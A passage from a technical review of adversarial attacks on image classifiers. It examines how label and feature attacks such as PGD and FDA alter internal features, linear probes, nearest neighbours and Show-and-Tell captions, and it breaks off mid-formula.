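They also identified the most important neurons for each image and measured what share were important only after the attack. Among the top 2% of neurons, this share peaked at 60% to 70% in the late layers, then fell sharply at the very end of the network.

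Each transformer block adds its output to a running sum, which residual connections carry forward. Even in the late layers, the attack changed this sum less than it changed the individual blocks' outputs. Islam and colleagues suggest that the residual connections preserve some of the original input. A task that uses the sum might therefore be harmed less than the changes in the blocks' outputs would suggest.

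This attack targeted the features, so their final turn toward the target was expected. The small change needed in the first layers is more informative. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) similarly matches medical images to the features of other images. The matched images were significantly more sensitive to Gaussian noise than the originals, so much so that adding noise and checking whether the label changes can detect them. The attack seems to move the features to an unstable position.

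*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that process both images and text. It computes a separate attack for each transformer block, minimizing the cosine similarity between that block's clean and attacked features, and follows the effect through all the vision and language layers. These methods can trace how a disturbance spreads through a transformer, but because they attack features, they don't measure how large a disturbance an ordinary label attack would cause.

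### Where the features go

The distance an attacked image's features move does not show where they end up. Dong, Su and colleagues studied where they end up in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), two years before FDA, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ganeshan and colleagues.

They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and made ten attacked versions of each, aimed at the ten least likely classes. Each attack had to fool AlexNet (an early ImageNet classifier), VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. Instead of a fixed limit per pixel, it had a penalty on the Euclidean size of the change. For each attacked image, they took the features from the last convolutional layer and computed two ratios:

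r₁ = (average distance to clean images of the original class) / (average distance between clean images of the original class)

r₂ = (average distance to clean images of the target class) / (average distance between clean images of the original and target classes)

If the attack left the features alone, both ratios would average 1. The actual averages were:

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
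| r₁, relative to the original class | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| r₂, relative to the target class | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In ResNet-18, attacked images of hounds were on average 34% further from clean ones than the clean ones were from one another. They were also 24% closer to the target class than clean images of hounds were.

Individual neurons showed a similar change. One neuron in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in clean photographs. When shown attacked images, it responded mostly to other objects that the network now labelled as birds, and did not respond to real birds. Dong and colleagues found this pattern most clearly in neurons for high-level concepts such as objects and parts. The responses of neurons for low-level concepts such as colour and texture depended more on what the image actually contained.

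They concluded that the features would also mislead other tasks, such as object detection and visual question answering, but they didn't test any. The ratios alone don't support a claim that broad, because they compare an attacked hound with other hounds, not with the clean version of the same photograph. In the worked example with four features, the attack replaced the evidence for "hound" but left the lawn and the pose intact, and that would also raise r₁ and lower r₂. The neuron results are stronger evidence that the features are unusable, at least for a task that has to name the bird.

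Attacked features can differ from ordinary features of the target class even when r₂ is low. Dong and colleagues modelled the clean features of each class as a Gaussian distribution and tried to detect attacked images by how poorly their features fit the class that the network predicted. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.82 for AlexNet, 0.85 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-18. The difference they detected could be information about the original image or just noise.

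When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on attacked images, with an added penalty for moving the features, r₁ fell to 0.98 or 0.99 and r₂ rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. This agrees with the later CKA results.

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Mao, Zhong and colleagues found that features moved in the same direction under PGD. They plotted the penultimate-layer features of CIFAR-10 images with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while keeping neighbours together. In an undefended network, attacked deer images split into well-separated groups according to their new labels, and trucks misclassified as birds moved in among the real birds. A t-SNE map can distort distances between groups, but the result agrees with the "leap" to another class mean that Su and colleagues later measured on the same dataset.

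Mao and colleagues also measured how close the features of attacked images are to those of their false class. They divided the average distance from the attacked images to clean images of that class by the average distance among those clean images. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was 1.05 at a budget of 8 and 1.01 at a budget of 25. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratios at those budgets were 0.99 and 0.97. Even in these defended networks, the misclassified images were about as close to the false class as that class's clean images were to one another. Mao and colleagues infer that stronger attacks tend to push the features further toward the false class, but two other defences they tested on CIFAR-10 showed the opposite trend. They give no ratio for an undefended network.

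### Turning the features back into a picture

Ganeshan and colleagues based their claim that features survive partly on pictures made by feature inversion, which searches for an image that would produce a given set of features. If φ_k(x′) stands for the features of the attacked image x′ at layer k, the search starts from some image u and changes its pixels to

minimize ‖φ_k(u) − φ_k(x′)‖₂ + λR(u)

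The first term makes the features of u match those of x′. The second is a regularizer, which penalizes images that don't look natural, and λ sets its weight. It is needed for deep layers because many different images produce nearly the same features there, and most of those images look like static. Mahendran and Vedaldi's original method uses two regularizers. The total variation norm penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and an L6 norm penalizes extreme pixel values.

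This wasn't enough for the deepest layers. Ganeshan and colleagues found that the search could match the features well and still return an image full of fine detail that a person couldn't interpret. They made three changes:

1. They split each gradient into coarse and fine patterns using a Laplacian pyramid, then strengthened the coarse part and weakened the fine part. This encourages the search to build up large shapes.
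2. They normalized the gradients of the matching term and the regularizer separately before combining them, so that neither could drown out the other.
3. They dropped the L6 term and used Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step sizes.

In several layers of VGG-16, the pictures made from the features after a PGD-LL attack look very similar to those made from the clean features. The same is true of Mixed_7b, a late block of Inception-V3, after a PGD attack. FDA leaves little of the original image visible in the Inception-V3 picture or in those from the later VGG-16 layers.

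These results come from earlier layers than the pre-logits, where the distances were large, so the two findings need not conflict. The VGG-16 pictures in the supplement stop at the last convolutional layer, before the two fully connected layers that produce the pre-logits. Mixed_7b is one block before the end of Inception-V3's convolutional layers. At both points the features still form a grid with a vector for each position, which can hold an outline that later pooling or mixing would blur. The pictures therefore support the claim for late spatial features, but not for the single vector that a captioner receives.

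The pictures have other weaknesses as evidence. They cover only a few selected images, and Ganeshan and colleagues didn't score how closely any picture matched the original. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* that the picture such a search finds depends strongly on the random starting image and, without the regularizer, doesn't resemble a natural photograph at all.

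A blurred picture also doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost. The attacked image x′ always matches its own features exactly, and it looks like the clean image to a person, whichever attack produced it. A perfect search for x′ would therefore return a recognizable hound even after FDA. The actual search returns something else because it favors smooth images and coarse shapes over the fine perturbation in x′. The contrast between PGD and FDA still shows which smooth images have features similar to those of x′ after each attack, but it also reflects the regularizer and the gradient normalization.

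Some methods train a second network to invert the features. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trains one to predict a weighted average of all the natural images that could have produced the features. Such a network can fill in grass behind a dog because dogs often stand on grass in its training images. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) inverts ResNets and a vision transformer using diffusion models, which are trained to generate realistic images. Stronger generators make better pictures, but they make it harder to tell which details came from the features.

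Teterwak and colleagues trained a generator to reconstruct clean images from only a classifier's 1,000 logits, or class scores. Even with a standard ResNet-152, the generator recovered colours, textures and general backgrounds, but it lost exact positions, the number of objects and whether the image was mirrored. Standard classifiers evidently keep much more information about an image than its class, contrary to what complete neural collapse would imply. But the logits encode much of this detail, and a label attack changes the logits.

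They also had four people compare pairs of reconstructions for 64 images, and 76.5% of the choices favoured those from an adversarially trained ResNet over those from a standard one. The adversarially trained network also scored better on LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference (0.31 against 0.38, where lower is better). But when they compared their inversion method with another on the same network, people chose their method's reconstructions 87.5% of the time, while the other method scored slightly better on LPIPS. The researchers suspect this is because the other method was trained on a very similar measure.

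*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) uses PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel. Reconstructions from the features of an adversarially trained VGG-16 scored 2.7 decibels better than those from a standard one. Such scores could quantify what the 2019 pictures show if they were computed for reconstructions from the clean, PGD and FDA features of many images, with reconstructions of unrelated photographs as a baseline.

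## Can the correct class still be read from attacked features?

With feature inversion, a person has to judge the result by looking at a picture. A stricter test is whether a simple procedure can recover the original class from the attacked image's features. This test is hard to pass because label attacks try to change the class. Features that pass it probably also retain much of the information about the background and pose.

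### Where the original label ends up

Ganeshan and colleagues begin with the class scores. They rank all the classes from most to least probable, before and after the attack. The old label is the top class for the clean image, and the new label is the top class for the attacked image. Two numbers describe how the ranking changed:

- Old Label New Rank (OLNR) is the old label's position after the attack.
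- New Label Old Rank (NLOR) is the position that the new label had before the attack.

Suppose a network with five classes ranks a clean photograph as hound, terrier, wolf, cat, airplane. Three attacks might change the ranking like this:

| Ranking after the attack | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|
| terrier, hound, wolf, cat, airplane | 2 | 2 |
| airplane, hound, terrier, wolf, cat | 5 | 2 |
| airplane, cat, wolf, terrier, hound | 5 | 5 |

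The fooling rate counts all three as equal successes. But the first attack only replaced the label with that of a similar dog, and the second produced an absurd label while leaving "hound" in second place. Only the third removed "hound" from the top of the list. Ganeshan and colleagues average both numbers over the images whose label changed, and they take higher values to mean a stronger attack.

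On ResNet-152, which has 1,000 classes, nearly every attack they ran had a fooling rate close to 100%, but the ranks were very different. The first two columns of numbers are for a budget of 4. The last two, from their supplement, are for larger budgets with more steps:

| Attack | NLOR, budget 4 | OLNR, budget 4 | OLNR, budget 8 | OLNR, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CW | 5 | 22 | 85 | 68 |
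| PGD-ML | 21 | 247 | 427 | 452 |
| PGD-LL | 594 | 90 | 307 | 358 |
| FDA | 413 | 380 | 686 | 726 |

If an attack moved the original class to a random position below first, its average rank would be about 501. At a budget of 4, PGD-CW leaves it at an average rank of 22, so the network still scores it in the top few percent of classes. PGD-LL changes the predicted label to a very different class but leaves the original class at an average rank of 90.

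The attacks' objectives explain most of this. Unlike PGD-CW, PGD-ML keeps lowering the old label's score after the predicted label has changed. Its OLNR is therefore much higher, even though both attacks usually end on a class similar to the original. PGD-LL lowers the old label's score only while that label still has much of the probability.

At the larger budgets, FDA's values are well above 501, which means the old label ranks lower than chance would put it. The ranking therefore still contains some information about the clean image. Someone who knew that the attacker had used FDA could look for the old label near the bottom of the ranking, but a captioner with fixed weights can't make that adjustment.

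The pattern also varies between networks. On Inception-V3, PGD-ML pushes the old label to rank 525 at a budget of 4 and to 670 at a budget of 8, fairly close to FDA's 768. On a CIFAR-10 network, where a random ordering of the ten classes would put the old label at about 6, PGD-CW leaves it at 7.0 and PGD-ML at 3.1, the reverse of their order on ImageNet. OLNR therefore doesn't support a general rule that label attacks leave the correct class near the top.

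A mild filter can bring the correct class back near the top of the network's ranking, though. Ganeshan and colleagues passed attacked images through a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges, before giving them to Inception-V3. With a budget of 8, PGD-LL still changed 42% of the labels, but the original label's average rank among those images was 2.6. It was 4.8 for PGD-ML and 23 for FDA. The label attacks depend on fine pixel patterns that smoothing disturbs, and they leave the evidence for the original class nearly intact in the image. This result doesn't show that the evidence survives in the attacked features, because the filter changes the pixels and the network then computes new features.

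### Linear probes

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested the inner layers with linear probes in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. A linear probe is a new head, made of a single linear layer, that predicts the class from the features at one layer. The researchers froze the weights of a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a separate probe on the clean CIFAR-10 features at each layer. Then they attacked the full classifier with a budget of 8 and ran the probes on the features of 128 attacked images.

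On clean images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images it was only slightly lower than on clean ones, except at the very last layers, where it collapsed. The average probability of the attacker's class rose only in those last layers. If an attack changed the classifier's prediction from dog to car, probes on most layers would still identify the image as a dog.

This is better evidence than the cosine distances because it measures whether a head trained on clean images still works, but it has limits. The early probes are fairly inaccurate even on clean images, so when an attack barely affects them, only a modest amount of class information has survived. CIFAR-10's classes are broad, such as dog and car, and telling a hound from a terrier might be much harder. Each probe also uses the layer's whole grid of features, whereas a captioner or an image search often uses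 a single vector from the end of the encoder, close to where the probes failed.

### The nearest neighbours of an attacked image

Another way to recover the class, without adding a new head, is to find the training images whose features at some layer are closest to those of the attacked image and look at their labels. This resembles image search more than a probe does.

Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, did this with a VGG-16 trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their budget was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 77 on the usual scale. The table shows how often the nearest neighbours gave the right digit:

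| VGG-16 layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 69% | not reported |
| 7 | 99% | 45% | 18% |
| 10 | 98% | 26% | 8% |
| 13 | 97% | 23% | 5% |

Under PGD, most of the nearest neighbours already belong to the wrong class at layer 7, and by layer 10 they predict the correct class less often than random guessing would. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's test, the correct class could be read from the features until almost the last layer. The two tests used different networks, datasets and methods, but the most obvious reason for the gap is the attack budget, which was nearly ten times as large on MNIST.

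Asadi and colleagues also tried to repair the attacked features by replacing the correlations between a layer's channels with those from a clean training image. At layer 13, this raised the network's accuracy under PGD from about 5% to 91%, but the repair seems to have taken the class largely from the clean image rather than from the attacked features. They had used the training image with the most similar pixels, which on MNIST usually shows the same digit. Accuracy was only 37% when they instead picked the closest image by its layer 7 features, and 20% when they used layer 13 features. These figures quite closely follow how often the nearest neighbour at each layer shows the correct digit.

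The kind of attack matters a great deal. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a classifier, DkNN, that uses neighbours from all the layers together:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose features are most similar to the input's.
2. For each candidate class, count the neighbours across all layers that belong to some other class.
3. Compare this count with the counts for several hundred held-out images with their correct labels. The share of those images with a count at least as high is the support for the candidate class.
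4. Choose the class with the most support. The amount of support is called the prediction's credibility.

They tested it on MNIST, on house numbers (SVHN) and on traffic signs (GTSRB). They used three attacks: FGSM, its iterated form BIM, and Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a wrong label. All of them targeted the ordinary network. On every dataset, DkNN's accuracy on the attacked images was lowest under BIM and highest under Carlini–Wagner:

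| Dataset | BIM, network alone | BIM, DkNN | Carlini–Wagner, network alone | Carlini–Wagner, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7% | 16.8% | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | 4.7% | 17.9% | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 6.5% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The layers together still identify the right class most of the time after a Carlini–Wagner attack, but usually not after BIM. DkNN gave most of the attacked traffic signs a credibility below 0.5, while the ordinary network was often more than 90% confident in its mistakes. In the lower layers, the attacked images' neighbours had a wider mix of labels than those of clean images, so the attack had done some harm even there.

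In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) compared four attacks that limit the perturbation by different norms: L∞, L2 (the Euclidean length), L1 (the sum of the changes) and L0 (the number of pixels changed). They used two small MNIST networks and a VGG-style CIFAR-10 network, with about 12,000 attacked images for each. For each image that had moved from one class to another, they measured what share of its neighbours among the training images of those two classes belonged to the original class.

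In the first layers, most neighbours came from the correct class under every attack. For the L1 and L2 attacks, this was often still true near the last hidden layer, even though the network misclassified the image. The L0 attack ended with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class. The L∞ attack (PGD) had the strongest effect. Almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers in the CIFAR-10 network and one of the MNIST networks, but only at the end in the other MNIST network.

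The experiment doesn't show whether the L∞ norm explains PGD's larger effect, because PGD also searches differently from the other three attacks. It searches for the most misleading image within its budget, so it continues far past the decision boundary, while the others look for small perturbations or stop when the label changes. Perturbation size alone doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, PGD's perturbations were about seven times as long as the L2 attack's in Euclidean terms, but the L0 attack's were longer still and disrupted the neighbours less than PGD's did. Testing a version of PGD that stops at the boundary would show how much of the difference comes from the norm. Most studies of label attacks use the full-budget version of PGD, so its results are the relevant ones for other vision tasks.

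### Damage the attacker didn't aim for

If a label attack changed only the evidence for the class, other properties of the features would stay normal. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, found that they don't. They added a small network to the encoder's last features and trained it on clean images with a contrastive objective, which doesn't use class labels. The network learns to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops or recoloured copies, and dissimilar vectors for different photographs. For a matching pair i and j, the loss is

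−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where z stands for the vectors and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar ones. A low loss means that the features make it easy to match a photograph with its own crops.

Label attacks raised this loss, although the attacker's objective didn't include it. The features had become worse at a task that is similar to image retrieval and doesn't involve naming the class. This counts against the simplest geometric account, in which the attack moves the features only along the rows of W. It fits better with the idea that pixel changes have side effects as they pass through the layers.

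Mao and colleagues then countered the attack by adding a second small perturbation to the attacked image, chosen to lower the contrastive loss that the attack had raised. They gave the result to the unchanged classifier. The method does not require knowing the true class. It improved accuracy on attacked images over the best earlier defences by more than 7.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100, 11.8 on SVHN and 3.0 on ImageNet. Random perturbations were ineffective, so the improvement evidently came from using the contrastive loss to choose the perturbation.

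The search computes new features from the pixels, which still show the original object, so the recovery doesn't prove that the attacked feature vector contained the class. A captioner that received only the attacked features couldn't compute new ones.

Reversal might also fail against an attacker who plans for it and raises the classification loss while keeping the contrastive loss low, which would leave nothing to repair. Mao and colleagues argue that keeping the contrastive loss low makes the attack on the classifier weaker, and they report that the defence still helped. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) independently confirmed part of their results. Attacks computed on the underlying classifier alone left the defended system with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.79% in the original work. These attacks ignore the defence, so reversal ought to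 work best against them.

### When the attacker aims at the inner layers

The evidence so far comes mostly from attacks on the final label. If the network's inner layers inherently preserved information about the correct class, attacks on those layers should also fail to remove it.

Papernot and McDaniel attacked DkNN with the feature attack of Sabour and colleagues. For each image, they chose a guide image from another class whose first-layer features were already close, then changed the original image to match the guide at that layer. Wrong neighbours at the first layer are likely to lead to wrong neighbours at later layers. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a perturbation budget of about 77, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of about 26. Many of the successful images looked ambiguous or seemed to show the guide's digit, so a person might have made the same mistake.

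The low figure for MNIST is encouraging for the defence, but it comes from one attack with one choice of layer and guide. An attack that directly targets the neighbours in every layer might be more successful. The budgets are also far above the 8 used in most of the feature experiments, and a perturbation that visibly changes the digit provides little evidence about the hidden damage that matters here.

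Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked individual probes in the same ResNet-152, again with a budget of 8, on 512 images. The targeted probe's accuracy fell to zero at every layer they tested, including the earliest layer and the middle layers, where the probes had worked almost normally after the ordinary label attack. This comparison is cleaner because the network, the probes and the budget stayed the same and only the attack's objective changed.

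The damage stayed local, however. Attacks on early layers mostly left the middle and late probes working, and attacks on middle layers spared the early and late ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to turn this into a defence. If each attack fools only some of the layers, a vote among the layers should still produce the right class. Their voting rule, CrossMax, works on a table with one row of class scores per layer:

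1. In each row, subtract the highest score, so that every layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. In each column, subtract the highest remaining score, so that no class benefits from one unusually confident layer.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

They combined this with a network fine-tuned to process several noisy, reduced copies of the image at once. Without any training on attacked images, their best systems kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8.

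Those figures didn't hold up. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and found that the voting rule and the random noise hid useful gradients from the attacker. They got around this in stages, testing 100 images with the same budget of 8. Each row from the third onward adds something to the attack in the row above:

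| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Compute the attack on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradients over many random versions of the input | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Use more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are the corrected figures. An earlier version of their report had a bug, found by Fort, that allowed perturbations ten times too large. The 72% system combined three such networks, and its trained models weren't public, so Zhang and colleagues attacked a somewhat weaker version. Even so, the drop from 62% to 11% leaves little hope for the approach.

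Averaging the scores is the step that matters most for the features. It gives the attacker one objective that covers many layers, and a single perturbation within the usual budget can mislead enough of them to change the result of the vote. The layers make different mistakes when an attacker targets them one at a time, but their mistakes don't have to differ.

This is consistent with the original probe measurements. After an ordinary label attack, the correct class is still readable through most of the network because the attacker had no reason to remove it. An attack optimized to remove it can do so within the same budget.

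Both the MNIST result and Sabour and colleagues' measurements on CaffeNet show that matching another image's features in an early layer takes a large perturbation. But the earliest probe's accuracy also fell to zero at a budget of 8, so features that are hard to replace can still be easy to push across a particular head's decision boundary.

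## Can a captioning system still describe an attacked image?

Ganeshan and colleagues tested captioning with Show-and-Tell, a system by Vinyals and colleagues that shared first place in a 2015 captioning contest. Its encoder is an Inception-V3, and a recurrent network generates the captions. Large vision-language models have since replaced captioners of this design. Show-and-Tell is still a useful test case because all its information about the photograph passes through the pre-logits, where Ganeshan and colleagues also measured how far each attack moves the features.

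The attacker in their main test has only the public Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet. The captioner's encoder started as the same network but was then fine-tuned for two million steps. Vinyals and colleagues added this training because a caption should include more than the objects a classifier can identify. If a picture contains a dog, grass and a frisbee, the caption should also give the colour of the grass and say what the dog is doing with the frisbee. The fine-tuned encoder may therefore carry information that the attacker's copy lacks.

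### Caption scores under attack

The test compared FDA with three label attacks: PGD-ML, PGD-LL and MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM is iterated FGSM with momentum. Each step follows an accumulated average of past gradients, which helps the attack work on networks other than the one it was computed for. Ganeshan and colleagues also gave the captioner white noise instead of a photograph, to measure its score when there is nothing to describe.

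Clean photographs scored 103.21 on CIDEr and white noise scored 2.84. The table gives the scores for attacked photographs from the Ganeshan and colleagues supplement, with the retained share in brackets:

| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ML | 71.72 (69%) | 47.95 (45%) | 35.25 (32%) |
| PGD-LL | 80.41 (77%) | 47.13 (44%) | 23.58 (21%) |
| MI-FGSM | 63.20 (60%) | 49.23 (46%) | 38.33 (35%) |
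| FDA | 16.33 (13%) | 4.90 (2%) | 3.35 (0.5%) |

Ganeshan and colleagues don't report the retained share, but it follows from their scores:

retained share = (attacked score − noise score) / (clean score − noise score)

For PGD-ML at a budget of 8, this share is (47.95 − 2.84) / (103.21 − 2.84), or 45%. A share of 100% would mean that the attack did no harm, and 0% that the captioner did no better than it would on static.

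FDA does much more damage than the label attacks at every budget, and FDA at a budget of 4 does more damage than any label attack at 16. The label attacks still lower the captioner's score by more than half at a budget of 8, and PGD-LL lowers it by nearly four fifths at 16.

In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) trained two plain captioners that scored 77.0 and 67.9 on clean COCO photographs. Show-and-Tell under PGD-ML is about as good as these captioners at a budget of 4 and clearly worse at a budget of 8, though the comparison is rough because the test images may differ.

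CIDEr is an average over many photographs, so a score of 48 could mean that nearly half the captions are as good as before and the rest are worthless, or that most captions still name the scene but get the main object wrong. Ganeshan and colleagues don't give the spread of scores, which would show which is closer to the truth.

SPICE comes closer to measuring content. It breaks a caption into objects, attributes and relations, and checks how many of these also appear in the human captions. Captions score 18.07 on clean photographs and 1.00 on white noise. As the budget grows, PGD-ML lowers the score to 13.56, 9.60 and 7.68, which preserves 74%, 50% and 39% of the clean score's margin over noise. FDA lowers it to 4.28, 2.04 and 1.71, which preserves 19%, 6% and 4%.

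Ganeshan and colleagues remark that scores for content, such as SPICE, fall much further than the others. Most of that difference comes from the baseline, the score for captioning white noise. BLEU-1 counts how many of a caption's single words appear in the human captions, so a stock sentence full of words like "a" and "on" does fairly well whatever the picture shows, and white noise still scores 37.60. PGD-ML at a budget of 8 lowers BLEU-1 only from 71.61 to 57.04, but that leaves 57% of its original margin over the noise score, not far from SPICE's 50%. Under FDA, both keep about 6%.

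The noise baseline of 2.84 may be slightly too low, because a fluent caption for a different photograph would probably share a few phrases with the right one by chance and score higher. Raising the baseline to 10 would only lower PGD-ML's retained share at a budget of 8 from 45% to 41%.

Ganeshan and colleagues write that the features "retain high-level semantic information" about the clean image, but the caption scores support a weaker claim. The features are still usable after a label attack, since the captioner does far better with them than with noise, but they lose about half their value to the captioner at the budget used in most of the feature experiments.

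### How much of the survival is poor transfer?

The captions may survive partly because attacks computed on the public encoder work less well on the fine-tuned one. This could also exaggerate the gap between FDA and PGD if FDA transfers better, which it does at least between different architectures. In their supplement, Ganeshan and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-152 with a budget of 16 and tested them on Inception-V3. FDA changed 56.6% of the labels, ordinary PGD 32.5%, and PGD-LL 9.4%.

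MI-FGSM helps separate the two explanations because it is a label attack that transfers well. It changed 61% of the labels in the same test, slightly more than FDA. If captions survived PGD mainly because it transfers poorly, they should not survive MI-FGSM. But the captioner scores 49.23 under MI-FGSM at a budget of 8, about the same as under PGD and ten times its score under FDA. This suggests that the attack's objective matters more than its ability to transfer, though it doesn't settle the matter, because transferring to a fine-tuned copy is not the same as transferring to a different architecture.

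Ganeshan and colleagues also ran a white-box test on the captioner's own encoder. The budget is 8 in both columns, and the retained shares are again in brackets:

| | Gray-box CIDEr | White-box CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.21 | 94.90 |
| PGD-ML | 47.95 (45%) | 31.70 (31%) |
| MI-FGSM | 49.23 (46%) | 31.21 (31%) |
| FDA | 4.90 (2%) | 4.14 (1%) |
| White noise | 2.84 | 2.84 |

When the attacker has the captioning system's exact encoder, the share of the clean score retained under PGD-ML drops from 45% in the gray-box test to 31%. So fine-tuning seems to account for about a third of what survived in the gray-box test. The comparison is approximate because the clean scores differ between the tests, and Ganeshan and colleagues don't explain why.

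A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't clearly say what PGD-ML attacked in the white-box test. PGD-ML needs class probabilities, but a captioner outputs only words. The attack may have used the old ImageNet head, put back on the fine-tuned encoder. That head no longer fits the features exactly, so the attack might be weaker than a true white-box label attack. Or the attack may have lowered the probability of the caption's words, in which case the 31% doesn't describe a label attack.

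The experiment also lacks a control with random perturbations. The white-noise run replaces the whole photograph, so it can't serve as one. Adding random noise of up to 8 to each pixel would show how much of the loss under PGD comes from the captioner doing worse on grainy pictures in general, and how much comes from the attack's direction.

### Equal distances, unequal captions

Show-and-Tell generates its caption solely from the 2,048 pooled features at the end of Inception-V3. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) demonstrated this in *Mimic and Fool* by changing the pixels of a blank image until its features matched those of a real photograph. They repeated this for 1,000 COCO photographs. The resulting images looked like noise to a person, but Show-and-Tell gave 74.0% of them exactly the same caption as the matching photograph. Most of the other captions were similar to the originals.

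Even so, the cosine distance an attack moves these features is a poor guide to the damage it does to the captions. These are the distances for Inception-V3 next to the gray-box caption scores:

| Attack | Budget | Cosine distance | Rank distance | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ML | 8 | 0.51 | 16.1 | 47.95 |
| FDA | 4 | 0.51 | 18.7 | 16.33 |
| FDA | 8 | 0.55 | 19.0 | 4.90 |
| PGD-ML | 16 | 0.56 | 16.5 | 35.25 |

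PGD-ML with a budget of 8 moves the features as far as FDA with a budget of 4, but the captions' CIDEr score is three times as high after PGD-ML. When both attacks have a budget of 8, the distances differ by only 0.04, but the score is ten times as high after PGD-ML. PGD-ML with a budget of 16 moves the features slightly further than FDA with a budget of 8, but the score is still seven times as high after PGD-ML.

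The rank distance, which measures how much the attack changes the order of the features when ranked by size, is a better guide. Across the nine combinations of PGD-ML, PGD-LL and FDA with the three budgets, a larger rank distance goes with a lower CIDEr score, except in two neighbouring pairs. But it gives little idea of how much the score falls, since the score drops by 70% between distances of 18.7 and 19.0. Nine points from one network are also limited evidence, and the distances were measured on the public encoder, not the fine-tuned one used for captioning.

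The pattern fits the geometric argument that a label attack makes large changes to the captioner's input vector along a few directions, while FDA disturbs the whole vector.

The original class's rank after the attack predicts caption damage no better than cosine distance does. On Inception-V3 with a budget of 8, PGD-ML pushes the original class down to an average rank of 670 and PGD-LL to only 327, yet the two attacks damage the captions almost equally.

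### Does the false label reach the caption?

An attack might make a caption describe the wrong object confidently, or just make it vague. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested whether the attacker's chosen class appears in the caption. They took 800 ImageNet photographs that Inception-V3 classified correctly and attacked each one toward a random class whose name shared at least one word with the vocabulary of the captioning model, Show-and-Tell. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, and iterated FGSM with a budget equivalent to about 38. Both attacks made the classifier output the chosen label every time.

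Chen and colleagues then captioned the attacked photographs with Show-and-Tell. They counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the name of the false class or of a category up to five levels above it. For an attack aimed at "broccoli", the words "vegetable" and "food" would both count. Even by this generous standard, a matching word appeared in only 34.5% of the captions after iterated FGSM and 22.4% after Carlini and Wagner's attack.

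So an attack that completely controls the label has much less control over the caption. However, a caption that leaves out the false class can still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues didn't score how well these captions described the original photographs. Together with the CIDEr results, their figures suggest that a label attack often removes correct details without replacing them with the attacker's class. Fine-tuning may again explain some of the failures.

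Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) later went further, claiming in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* that label attacks don't affect captions at all. They call the captions before and after the attack identical, but they show only two pairs and give no caption scores, and one caption changes from a player throwing a baseball to a player swinging a bat. They also found that cropping an attacked dog photograph by a few pixels changed its label from "tennis ball" back to a breed of dog. Ordinary resizing and cropping before captioning could therefore have disabled their attacks, in which case the captions wouldn't show whether the attacks corrupt the features.

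### Attacks designed for captioners

Show-and-Tell has no general resistance to small perturbations, as Chen and colleagues showed with an attack called Show-and-Fool. The attacker chooses a complete sentence and looks for a perturbation δ that makes the captioner write it. At each position t in the sentence, the captioner computes a logit z_t(k) for every word k in its vocabulary, given the image and the words before it. If S_t is the word the attacker wants there, the loss is

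Σₜ max{ −κ, max_{k≠Sₜ} zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) }

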